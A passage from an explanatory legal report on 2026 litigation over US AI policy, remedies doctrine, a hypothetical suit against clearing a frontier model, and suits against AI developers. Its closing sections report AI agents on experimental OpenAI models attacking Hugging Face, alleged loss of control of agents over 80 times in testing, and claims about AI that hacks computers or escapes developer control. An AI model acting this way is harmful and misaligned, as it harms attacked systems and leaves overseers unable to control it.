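Legion, a legal technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued the Commerce Department over the June directive after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. Anthropic did not bring the lawsuit.

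Legion probably had standing, even though the government could have argued that its letter restricted only foreign nationals and that Anthropic had chosen to cut off everyone else. Courts let a regulated company's customers sue when the regulation predictably harms them, and a developer that cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign may well cut off all of them. The export control exclusion was a greater obstacle because it left Legion with only constitutional claims and the narrow argument that the department had plainly exceeded its powers.

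No judge ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the case once the government lifted the directive. Legion could have tried to continue, since a defendant who stops the disputed conduct after a lawsuit begins does not automatically end the case. Lin applied this principle to Anthropic's own claims, noting that the government still defended its actions and had declined to accept a court order against them. But Legion had its access back and little reason to keep paying lawyers. The case therefore left unresolved whether giving a foreign user access to a model over the internet counts as an export, and the government could issue another such directive.

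Lifting the directive was also a decision about risk. Officials had said the two models endangered national security, then accepted guardrails they had negotiated with the developer. Someone who thought the guardrails too weak would have had more trouble suing than Legion did. Such a person would have lost no service, and the exclusion would have barred an ordinary claim that the department gave poor reasons for changing its mind.

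### The request for the secret framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, used the Freedom of Information Act to request documents on the August framework. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies were involved and what legal authority it rested on, and it asked the court for a preliminary injunction. One of its supporting statements came from Josh Becker, a California state senator.

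The October reply withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total.

A records request avoids most of the standing problem because, as in *Akins*, the refusal to release the information is itself the injury. The Act also requires the government to justify withholding a record, and a judge can read the record in private to check. But judges give considerable weight to the government's explanation when the government says disclosure would harm national security, and the test at the centre of the framework is classified.

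Even if Protect Democracy wins, it will get only documents, not a ruling on whether the framework is lawful or whether officials used it well. But the documents might show whether anyone could challenge the framework.

### Voluntary on paper

Allen argues that the framework works as a licence because officials now in effect decide, without any legislation, whose models reach the market and who may use them. The administration's answer is in the executive order, where Trump called the framework voluntary and said the section on it must not be read as authorising a licence. A developer can keep its model to itself until launch day, and the order gives officials no power to forbid the launch.

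The order supports the administration up to a point, but Trump did not say what happens to a company that stays out, and Anthropic's experience that year gave developers reason to be careful. The Commerce Department sent its June directive ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic is an unusual case, however, because it had been in a public fight with the Pentagon. Allen offers no example of officials punishing a company for refusing to take part in the framework, so the claim that the framework is a licence remains a reasonable but unproven suspicion.

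The table applies the reviewability tests to each decision. A claimant would also need standing.

| Decision | Who acted | Is it final? | Whose rights changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop using Anthropic's products, 27 February | The President, then individual agencies | Only at agencies that had finished deciding | Anthropic's, because it could no longer compete for the work |
| Supply-chain-risk designations, 3 March | The Secretary of War | Yes | Anthropic's, and those of contractors on Pentagon work |
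| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The President | The APA does not cover it | Nobody's directly |
| Finding that a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director | Possibly | Nobody's, unless an agency attaches a benefit or penalty to it |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | The Commerce Department | Probably, but the export control exclusion blocks most claims | Anthropic's directly, and its users' as a result |
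| Voluntary framework, 1 August | Several departments | Hard to tell while it is secret | Nobody's, if developers really can refuse |

Whether developers can refuse would decide much more than the last row. If officials penalise developers that refuse, a court could probably review the framework and would probably find it unlawful, because Trump's order doesn't authorise a compulsory scheme and Congress hasn't created one. If developers are free to refuse, a claimant can't get past the first stage, and the government hardly needs a statute to accept a company's offer to show it a model.

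The government might argue that an informal threat can't count as a final decision because officials had no power to carry it out. It made nearly the same argument about Hegseth's post, and Lin rejected it. Her reasoning would help a developer that had an email from an official warning it not to release a model, but it would do little for a claimant whose only evidence was that every large company seemed to be taking part. Companies may join for their own reasons, since early contact with the government could help a developer win contracts or give it some protection if its model later causes harm.

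A business left off the list of trusted partners might also have a claim. A security company that gets a powerful new model a month after its rival, for example, has suffered a loss of its own. But the developer helps choose the partners, so the government would argue that a private company made the choice, and the business would need the secret records to show otherwise.

### Who sued, and for what

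Anthropic sued because it had lost contracts and stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue, Legion because it had lost a service, and Protect Democracy because it had not received documents. None asked a judge to decide whether the government had tested a model thoroughly enough or whether a model was too dangerous to release.

Three watchdog groups brought another lawsuit on 2 November over Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory project on military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports their claim that the Pentagon broke a law requiring open meetings, public records and balanced membership on advisory committees. One of the groups, Public Citizen, failed to prove its members' risk in the tyre case. On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's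 records, and the case continues. Public Citizen's co-president is worried about contractors' influence over spending and AI weapons, but the legal claim concerns secrecy and membership. Like Protect Democracy, the groups rely on a law that gives the public access to information.

Members of the public with views on the Anthropic dispute could take part only as *amici curiae*, outsiders whom a court allows to submit arguments. Amici in the D.C. Circuit included Catholic theologians, former judges, retired military leaders and employees of OpenAI and Google. They did not have to show an injury, but they could not bring their own claims or stop the parties from settling.

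On 4 March, Michael thought that he and Amodei were "very close" to a contract. If they had signed it, there might have been no lawsuit five days later. The two restrictions in dispute protect people other than Anthropic, including Americans whom the military might use AI to watch. Those people had no say in the contract, and under *Clapper* few of them could have sued over a surveillance programme that officials had not yet begun, or had begun in secret.

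## What courts can order and what follows

A claimant who wins a case about widely spread harm needs an order that also helps people who did not sue. The main remedies differ in how much they help those people.

| Remedy | What the judge does | Effect on people outside the case |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States that the decision is unlawful, without ordering anything | They benefit if the government applies the ruling to them too |
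| Quashing or vacating | Cancels the decision | They benefit automatically, because the decision no longer applies to anyone |
| Sending back | Tells the agency to decide again, and may or may not cancel the old decision meanwhile | They benefit only if the new decision is better |
| Injunction | Orders the government to do something or stop doing it | In American federal courts, they benefit only as far as the claimant's own relief requires |
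| Continuing supervision | Keeps the case open and checks progress | They benefit for as long as the judge persists |

A declaration works well against a government that respects the courts. The order in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case covered one debt, but it undermined every debt calculated the same way. But in *Juliana*, the Ninth Circuit thought a declaration would not remedy the young plaintiffs' injuries.

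Sending a decision back often gives the claimant only a better explanation, as the Campaign Against Arms Trade found when ministers made the missing assessment and resumed licensing. Cancelling a decision can harm people who wanted a stricter one. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit cancelled an EPA rule on power station pollution that drifts across state lines. Five months later it restored the rule until the EPA could write a better one, because a flawed rule protected people more than no rule. The replacement took effect only in 2015. A safety group that won a case against a weak testing rule for AI models would be wise to ask the court to leave the rule in place while the agency writes a better one, which American lawyers call remand without vacatur.

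Supervision requires more work from a judge than any other remedy. In 2015 Asghar Leghari, a Pakistani farmer, complained that his government was not carrying out its own climate policy. The Lahore High Court set up a commission to press the ministries to act, and by early 2017 they had completed about two-thirds of the priority measures. Wewerinke-Singh and Mead, in *The Future of Climate Litigation*, count the case among the field's landmarks. The judge could check progress against the government's existing plan, whereas the *Juliana* claimants had no such plan to offer the court.

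### *Trump v. CASA*

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States, including those whose parents were there unlawfully. Judges in three cases blocked the order for everyone in the country, using what lawyers call universal or nationwide injunctions.

On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave federal courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789. A judge may give each claimant "complete relief", but other people may benefit only incidentally. For example, if one resident wins an order making a neighbour turn off loud music, others on the street also benefit.

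Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, feared that constitutional rights would mean little to people who had not sued. The government might also lose every case, choose not to appeal, obey each order and keep applying the policy to everybody else. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026), the government's lawyer promised the Court that the government would appeal its losses over the citizenship order, and it did. The danger is greater where each person loses only 10 dollars, because hardly anyone else will sue.

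The loud music exception matters a great deal for diffuse interests because it covers relief that a court cannot divide. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) gives two earlier examples: the government either paid for a border wall or did not, and the census form either included a citizenship question or did not. Similarly, a judge who suspended the approval of an AI model could not suspend it only for the members of the association that sued. This indivisibility makes standing hard to prove, but it makes a broad order easier to justify once a claimant has proved standing.

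*CASA* has changed less than either side expected. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 nationwide injunctions between Trump's return to office and the ruling, and 14 were still in force a year later. Judges issued another 16 in that year, almost always after considering *CASA* and finding that nothing narrower would give the claimants complete relief. The slower pace may not be due only to *CASA*, because Trump signed 164 executive orders before the ruling and 104 in the year after it, which left less to challenge.

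### Class actions, vacatur and suits by states

Lawyers filed a class action for the affected babies immediately after *CASA*, and on 10 July 2025 a federal judge provisionally approved the class and blocked the citizenship order for all of them, according to the ACLU of New Jersey. The case reached the Supreme Court, which struck down the order on 30 June 2026. This was the second major Trump policy the Court had struck down that year, after his tariffs (Reuters, *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s birthright citizenship order*, 2026).

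The babies affected by the birthright citizenship order made a good class because each stood to lose the same thing, citizenship. A class of everyone whom an AI model exposes to a small risk would be much weaker. Its lead claimants would still need standing, and Justice Samuel Alito warned in *CASA* against approving nationwide classes without strictly applying the rules for class actions.

The APA offers a simpler route. It tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and for decades judges have read this as letting them vacate a rule for everyone. A court can also suspend agency action for everyone while a case continues. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) describes one such ruling.

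The government wants to end universal vacatur. On 13 October 2026 it asked the Supreme Court to hear a case about medical bills, in which Texas doctors had persuaded the lower courts to vacate part of a federal rule nationwide. It argues that "set aside" only tells a judge to disregard the unlawful rule in the case at hand. If the Court rejects that reading, the government wants judges to treat vacatur as optional. As of 18 November, the Court had not yet decided whether to take the case, according to WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court* (2026). Three justices have already expressed doubts about universal vacatur, while Justice Kavanaugh has defended it and Chief Justice Roberts once called the government's position "fairly radical".

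Sohoni answers the government with the Court's own method in *CASA*, where it interpreted a 1789 statute partly by looking at what judges did over the following decades. If the Court reads the APA the same way, practice after 1946 should count, and by the 1960s courts were cancelling agency decisions for everyone. The government can reply that long practice does not prove that Congress authorised it, but Sohoni's argument is still strong because Congress has had 80 years to correct the practice.

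The Texas case also shows why a remedy confined to the claimant can be useless. The doctors objected to a formula that insurers use, and WilmerHale sees no obvious way to change it for the doctors alone. People harmed by a rule that exempts AI developers from testing would be in the same position, because the rule applies to the developers and not to them. A judge would have to cancel the exemption for every developer it covers or leave the claimants without a remedy.

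States can sometimes win broad orders because people and costs cross their borders. After *CASA*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a nationwide block on the citizenship order for a group of states because affected children from elsewhere could move to those states. But states brought only 3 of the 16 cases that produced new nationwide injunctions, and the orders they win can be short-lived. In August 2026 the Supreme Court lifted an order that had protected 23 states and the District of Columbia from new restrictions on postal voting, as Law360's *High Court Lifts Block On Mail-In Ballot Changes* reported.

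### Interim relief and the navy's sonar

The American test for interim relief comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California using sonar, which finds submarines with loud pulses of sound. The NRDC argued that the sound would injure whales and dolphins and that the Navy should first have prepared an environmental impact statement. The trial judge let the exercises continue under restrictions, such as switching the sonar off when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

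Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) sets out the four questions a judge must ask:

- Is the claimant likely to win the case?
- Is the claimant likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order?
- Does the balance of hardship favour the claimant?
- Is the order in the public interest?

The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm because the NRDC's legal case was strong. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) called that too lenient and required the harm to be likely. It lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged, finding that the need for realistic training "plainly outweighs" the interests of people who study and watch the animals. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, noted that the Navy had predicted 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals and 564 physical injuries in its own assessment. She also thought judges could accept a lower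 likelihood of harm when the legal case was very strong.

In 1986, Judge Richard Posner had put a similar idea into a formula under which a judge should grant the order if P × C is greater than (1 − P) × D. P is the chance that the claimant will win, C is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and D is the irreparable harm to the other side if the judge wrongly grants it.

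Suppose a group has a 40% chance of winning a case about an AI model. The model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, an expected loss of $500 million, and a delay would cost the other side $100 million. Then P × C is $200 million and (1 − P) × D is $60 million, so the court should grant the order under the formula. But the group fails two requirements under *Winter*, because it is unlikely to win and the damage is unlikely to happen. Some appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, now accept "serious questions" about the law instead of a likely win, but they still require likely harm.

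*Winter* is therefore a poor test for rare disasters. The formula has the opposite weakness, since a claimant could win by inventing a figure for the damage, as the collider cases suggest. A judge could reduce that problem by requiring evidence for the 1% probability before weighing the size of the loss.

Courts weighing the harms to each side favor the government more when it cites national security. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April 2026 to suspend Anthropic's designation, it found only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side, MeriTalk reported. A safety group could argue that it fears for people's lives, not its revenue, but it would have to show that deaths were likely, whereas judges tend to accept officers' predictions about military needs. The Congressional Research Service also sees a tendency in recent Supreme Court rulings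 to find that the government is harmed whenever a judge blocks one of its policies.

### After the government loses

The Dutch government narrowly met the target the courts had set in *Urgenda*, a 25% cut in emissions from the 1990 level by 2020. In 2019 the country's environmental planning agency had called that target "out of reach", according to NL Times' *Greenhouse gas emissions*. Emissions that year were about 18% below the 1990 level. Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022) put the 2020 cut at 25.5%.

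Luck helped the Netherlands meet the court-ordered target. Stay-at-home advice during the pandemic did much to cut transport emissions by 4.5 million tonnes, and warm weather saved about 1.5 million tonnes in homes and offices. Without those 6 million tonnes, the cut would have been about 23%. Urgenda's director, Marjan Minnesma, said the government had succeeded through coincidence, "not because of policy" (NL Times, *Court-ordered climate goal reached; Coincidence due to pandemic, activists say*). That is a little harsh, since emissions from coal power stations fell by 80% between 2015 and 2020, and the government closed one plant in Amsterdam years early to help meet the target.

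The 25% minimum also applies to later years. On revised figures, Statistics Netherlands' *What is the scale of greenhouse gas emissions?* gives cuts of 26.2% for 2020, 24.9% for 2021 and 30.8% for 2022, so the country narrowly missed the minimum in 2021. By 2025 the cut had reached 36%. A court order can bring a country to a minimum without putting it on course for its next target, which for the Netherlands is a 55% cut by 2030. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Increase in greenhouse gas emissions in 2025* (2026), reaching that target now requires emissions to fall by 8.7 million tonnes a year, against an average of 2.4 million since 1990.

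The German parliament acted much faster. The Constitutional Court published *Neubauer* in April 2021, and parliament passed an amended law in June. The new law raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65%, set a target of 88% for 2040 and moved climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The court had required only a clearer path after 2030, so parliament went further than it had to. An election that September and a stricter EU target probably influenced it too. In 2024 parliament loosened the law, so a ministry no longer has to act at once when its sector misses a yearly limit.

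In June 2024 both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that Switzerland was already doing enough and saw no reason to take further action on the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment. The government agreed that August and criticised the Strasbourg court for widening associations' access to the courts. The government had a partial defence, because in 2023 voters had approved a law aiming for net zero emissions by 2050, and parliament had since adopted measures for the years up to 2030.

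The Committee of Ministers kept the Swiss case open in March 2025. It acknowledged the new legislation but asked Switzerland to show how it had quantified its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The Committee cannot fine a country, and its pressure on Switzerland is mainly diplomatic. Its strongest legal step is to ask the Court to rule that a state has failed to comply. It has done so only twice, against Azerbaijan and Turkey over jailed government critics.

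### Cases that outlast the technology

*Urgenda* took just over six years from the first claim to the Dutch Supreme Court's ruling, and *Juliana* took nearly ten. OpenAI was founded after the *Juliana* claimants sued in August 2015, and it had released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 by the time they lost for good in March 2025.

Climate claimants can tolerate some delay because greenhouse gases accumulate over decades, so a cut ordered in 2019 still does some good. Urgenda also had an enforceable order from the first court after about 19 months. But a ruling on whether officials properly assessed a particular AI model may come after people have stopped using it.

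Even when courts expedite urgent cases, they may not decide them in time. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and still took more than six months. In that time the Commerce Department issued and withdrew the directive that Legion challenged. American courts can decide a dispute that has already ended if it was too short to litigate and will probably happen again to the same claimant. That rule could help a claimant challenge repeated export directives, if the claimant is willing to keep paying for the case.

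Even a late order has some value if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. It can't do that once it has published the weights. Anyone can then copy them, run the model on their own computers without the developer knowing, and retrain it to remove its safety restrictions.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down but could not retrieve those that people already had. A court could not retrieve them either. Quashing a government approval of such a release would leave the copies in place, and an injunction would bind only the parties and those acting with them, not thousands of strangers in other countries.

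A claimant who wants to stop publication therefore needs an interim order beforehand, when the harm is hardest to prove. After publication, the evidence of harm may be better, but the government can argue that no order would remedy it. A judge could still order the agency to assess the next model properly, which would help the public but not undo the release.

A judge who allows the release of a dangerous model makes a more serious mistake than one who delays a harmless model by a month, because nobody can reverse the release, while the delay only deprives users of the model for that month. This is a good argument for short interim orders that give a court time to read the safety assessment. The argument is much weaker if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, because the delay would then protect hardly anyone.

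## A test case: an association challenges the clearance of a frontier model

No claimant in the 2026 lawsuits over federal decisions asked a judge whether officials had been right to clear a frontier model. A hypothetical case shows where such a claim would probably fail.

Suppose a developer builds a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. A government security agency tests it and clears it for general release. An association of 50,000 members obtains a summary of the tests. The association's expert concludes that criminals using the model would carry out 340 extra attacks on American hospitals each year, and that each attack would kill one patient on average. In a country of about 340 million people, that would raise each person's annual risk of death by 1 in 1 million.

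The figures are invented, but the industry also worries about the danger to hospitals. In August 2026, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter about AI threats to infrastructure such as hospitals, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.

No court has decided a case like this, so every prediction about it is an inference from rulings on other subjects, and some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

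### In a United States federal court

The association would probably fail on standing. Suppose criminals use the model for two years before better ones replace it. Each member's added risk of death is 1 in 500,000, less than half the lifetime risk that was enough for the NRDC in the methyl bromide case. The expected number of deaths is 680 nationwide but only 0.1 among the members. Counting risk over a lifetime, as the court did for the NRDC, wouldn't help the association because criminals would use the model for only two years. If the danger were one very large attack instead of many separate ones, the chance that at least one member would die would be smaller.

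The association would do better to recruit hospitals. The United States has about 6,000 of them, so 340 attacks a year would give each one about an 11% chance of being attacked within two years. No court has said that 11% is enough, but a judge would find it much harder to dismiss than 1 in 500,000.

Even a hospital would have trouble with causation, because a criminal would carry out the attack and might use a rival model if this one were unavailable. The hospital's best evidence would be government tests showing that this model could do things no available rival could.

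A hospital with standing would still need a reviewable act. Testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so a clearance would probably not be final agency action under *Bennett*. If Congress made clearance compulsory, the decision would be final, and the result would depend mostly on the agency's record. The agency would probably lose if it had never considered hospitals, but a few pages explaining why it expected few attacks would probably be enough to win.

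### In a Dutch civil court, and then in Strasbourg

Now suppose a Dutch agency clears the model and the 50,000 members live in the Netherlands. The association would probably have standing under Article 3:305a if its statutes covered patient safety.

In the Netherlands, the association would first have to choose the right court, because civil judges turn away claimants who can take the same complaint to an administrative court. It would normally challenge a formal decision with legal effects in the administrative court, which also admits associations that defend a general interest. It could go to the civil court over an informal statement that the agency had no concerns, whereas in the United States the informality of that statement would keep the association out of court.

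The association would probably lose on the merits, though this prediction is less certain. In *Urgenda* the judges could rely on a range of emissions cuts that governments had repeatedly endorsed. Here, experts would disagree about whether to expect 340 attacks a year or 10. The state could argue that better backups would protect hospitals more effectively than blocking one model. It could also argue that it lacks the power to block the model, because the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models.

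The Bonaire judgment suggests a better claim. The association could ask a court to order a plan to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks, as the Bonaire court ordered a plan to protect the island. The state has power over hospital security, and a judge can check whether a plan exists without deciding how dangerous the model is.

Secrecy might help the association, because the judges in the SyRI case held the government's refusal to disclose its model against it. But in SyRI the state had to justify its own intrusion on people's privacy. The complaint here is that the state failed to stop criminals, so the association would probably have to prove more.

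If the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the claim, the association would have four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. It would then have to persuade that court to extend the *KlimaSeniorinnen* rule beyond climate change, which the court has not readily done.

### In the EU General Court

The General Court in Luxembourg is the lower of the EU's two courts and hears most challenges to Commission decisions. The AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before they release a model, so the Commission issues no clearance in the ordinary sense.

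The nearest equivalent is in Article 93. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw its model. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Suppose it does, and the association thinks the commitments do nothing for hospitals.

The association would almost certainly lack standing. Under the *Plaumann* test, nothing sets its members apart from anyone else who might need a hospital. A hospital would probably fail too, since thousands of others are in the same position. The internal review procedure, which lets associations avoid *Plaumann*, covers only environmental law.

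### In the Kenyan High Court

If a Kenyan agency cleared the model, the association could sue in the public interest without identifying an injured member. It would have to say precisely which right the clearance threatened and how. The rights to life and health are obvious choices, and the constitution also entitles people to written reasons for official action likely to harm their rights.

The association would probably get a full hearing and might win a limited order, such as one requiring the agency to give reasons and decide again. The judge who stopped the Huduma Namba cards could rely on the Data Protection Act, but the Act's duty to assess impacts falls on whoever uses the data, so it wouldn't clearly apply to an agency that clears someone else's model. Without a similar statute for AI models, the judge would have to assess the danger on the evidence, and the association would have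 a much weaker case.

Interim relief would be easier to get in Kenya than under the American *Winter* test. Kenyan judges ask whether the case is arguable, whether the case would become pointless if they refused the order, and what the public interest requires. A developer's plan to publish a model's weights strongly supports granting the order on the second question. But a Kenyan order might not bind a foreign developer in practice, and criminals could use the model from another country to attack a hospital in Nairobi.

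### If the government does nothing

Suppose instead that the government never tests the model, and the association asks it to act. The table gives the probable results, which are again inferences.

| Court | What the association would do | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| United States federal court | Petition an agency for a rule requiring tests, then challenge the refusal | Fails on standing. An agency with no statutory power over models could also lawfully refuse. |
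| Dutch civil court | Bring much the same claim as before, since *Urgenda* was also about doing too little | Gets a hearing but probably loses, unless the government ignored warnings from its own experts |
| EU General Court | Ask the Commission to act, then sue under Article 265 of the EU treaty over its failure to do so | Fails, because the association can complain only about an act that the Commission should have addressed to it or that concerns it individually |
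| Kenyan High Court | Sue over the threat to life and health, since Kenyan law on administrative action covers omissions | Gets a hearing, and might win an order that the agency consider the request and answer it |

The legal difference between clearing a model and ignoring it is greatest in the United States and smallest in the Netherlands. Everywhere, though, the association would have weaker evidence if the government ignored the model. It could not rely on the agency's tests, as it did in the first version of the case. It would have to pay for its own, and it might not get access to the model before release. A government that worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason not to test.

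### How frontier AI differs from climate change

Associations have won climate cases partly because of facts that frontier AI lacks.

| | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed science | Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. | Experts agree that some incidents happened but disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. |
| Attribution | Nobody can trace one storm to one country, but scientists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet. | Investigators can sometimes trace an attack to one developer's model. Nobody can reliably calculate how much danger a release will add. |
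| Numerical target | The IPCC's range of 25 to 40% gave the Dutch courts a minimum, and scientists can estimate a remaining carbon budget. | No government has set a maximum acceptable risk. The computing threshold in the EU's AI Act decides which developers have extra duties. |
| Treaties | Nearly every country has joined the UN climate convention, and most have joined the Paris Agreement. | The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It sets no limit on risk and lets governments exclude national security. |
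| Control of the source | Emissions come from billions of sources, and each government can limit those on its own territory. | A few companies build the most capable models, mostly in the United States and China. |

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike with climate harm, nobody had to estimate OpenAI's share of a global total to attribute the attack. Mayer's objection that no individual is the victim of a climate wrong would therefore be much weaker if applied to an attack on a hospital. If investigators found that the attackers had used a particular model, a dead patient's family could identify the developer and any agency that had cleared the model. Before an attack, though, nobody knows who the victims will be.

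The last row matters most for the remedy. When the Netherlands cuts emissions, the world has slightly less carbon dioxide, whatever other countries do. If the Netherlands bans a model, Dutch hospitals may be no safer, because attackers elsewhere can still use it. Stopping an American developer from releasing a model, which the United States can do, could remove the danger entirely, at least until a competitor catches up. Orders from American courts would therefore be the most effective, but those courts are also among the hardest for the association to bring a case in.

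### Whether the *KlimaSeniorinnen* reasoning carries over

The association has a respectable argument in Strasbourg. The judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* were concerned about urgent and irreversible harm, and no government can recall a model once the developer has published its weights. They also feared that no court would be able to review government failures, and the same could happen here. In *Cannavacciuolo*, which concerned toxic waste near Naples, the Court accepted that there was a threat to life without proof that the waste had made each claimant ill.

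The Swiss government, or any other, could reply that the Court tied its rule for associations to climate treaties and to evidence that governments had accepted, and that neither exists for frontier AI. It could add that the Court created the rule because greenhouse gases come from countless ordinary activities, whereas a handful of companies make frontier models. The Court's older rules already worked where a danger had an identifiable source, as they did for the people killed by the Istanbul rubbish tip. The government could also argue that today's patients can vote, unlike the later generations who will suffer most from climate change.

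The point about sources is the best of these, but it doesn't fully answer the association. The residents near the Istanbul tip knew they were in danger because they lived beside it. A criminal could use the model to attack any hospital, so knowing who built it doesn't help identify who will be hurt. The older rules would work well for bereaved families but badly for anyone trying to prevent the first attack.

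The Court would probably still refuse to extend the rule today, mainly because the association's expert and the government's would disagree about the basic facts. A serious attack that officials had been warned about would probably do more to change the judges' minds than any argument about Article 34.

### Suing the developers instead

An association can avoid the questions about executive decisions by suing the developers directly. On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. The nonprofits want a judge to ban each developer from building or deploying anything more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026).

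They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
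- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite a statement Anthropic filed with the securities regulator two days before the lawsuit, warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups say harm has already happened, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

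The groups have a much better chance of establishing standing than Tamlyn Hunt had in federal court. Until California voters changed the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, anyone could use it to sue on the public's behalf. A private claimant must now have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property. But the voters did not adopt the federal requirements of traceability and redressability, as Justice Kelli Evans explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* (Evans, 2023).

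In that case, an association of more than 37,000 doctors objected to an insurer's policy of discouraging referrals outside its network. The association's lawyer estimated that staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding, for instance by writing a guide for doctors. The court held that staff time spent this way can count as lost money or property if the organisation was pursuing a genuine existing mission, but that the cost of preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

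Under California's statute, an organisation can't rely on its members' injuries but may be able to rely on its own spending, which is almost the reverse of the federal rule in *Alliance*. The 50,000 members in the invented case would therefore add nothing to a claim in California, but a few hundred hours of staff time might be enough.

The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). That claim closely matches the California test. They will still have to show that they diverted them because of these companies' practices, and the companies may argue that the groups were already campaigning against AI.

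The defendants would also find it hard to move the case to federal court. The usual ground is that the parties come from different states, but a company sued in its home state normally cannot use it, and most of these companies have their headquarters in California.

The nonprofits' main difficulties come later. The hacking claims are the strongest because California law already protects computers from unauthorised access. No law expressly forbids building a more capable model, so the claim against doing so depends on persuading a judge that the practice is unfair or a public nuisance.

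The freeze would be hard to enforce. A new model might be better at biology and worse at programming, and a judge would have to decide whether that made it "more capable". The order would bind only the defendants, so other developers could keep building stronger models. It would also leave existing models in use, including any that the groups blame for past attacks. A judge is more likely to order better containment and monitoring during tests, because these measures address the proven incidents more directly and are easier to check.

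### The state attorneys general

Public officials are also suing OpenAI. A state attorney general generally doesn't need to show a personal injury, because the law authorises the office to sue for the public. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued in June 2026 over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to children and others. On 28 September he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). That request was still pending in mid-November.

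On the Friday before Uthmeier filed his motion on Monday, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. The motion therefore cannot have caused the pause, though his lawsuit was already three months old.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The suits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, but the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). A judge would have trouble enforcing such an order, because it leaves undefined whose values count and how to test for them.

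California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a more focused case on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance for testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

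The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI entities, the penalty would be at most $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but the injunction Bonta wants would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

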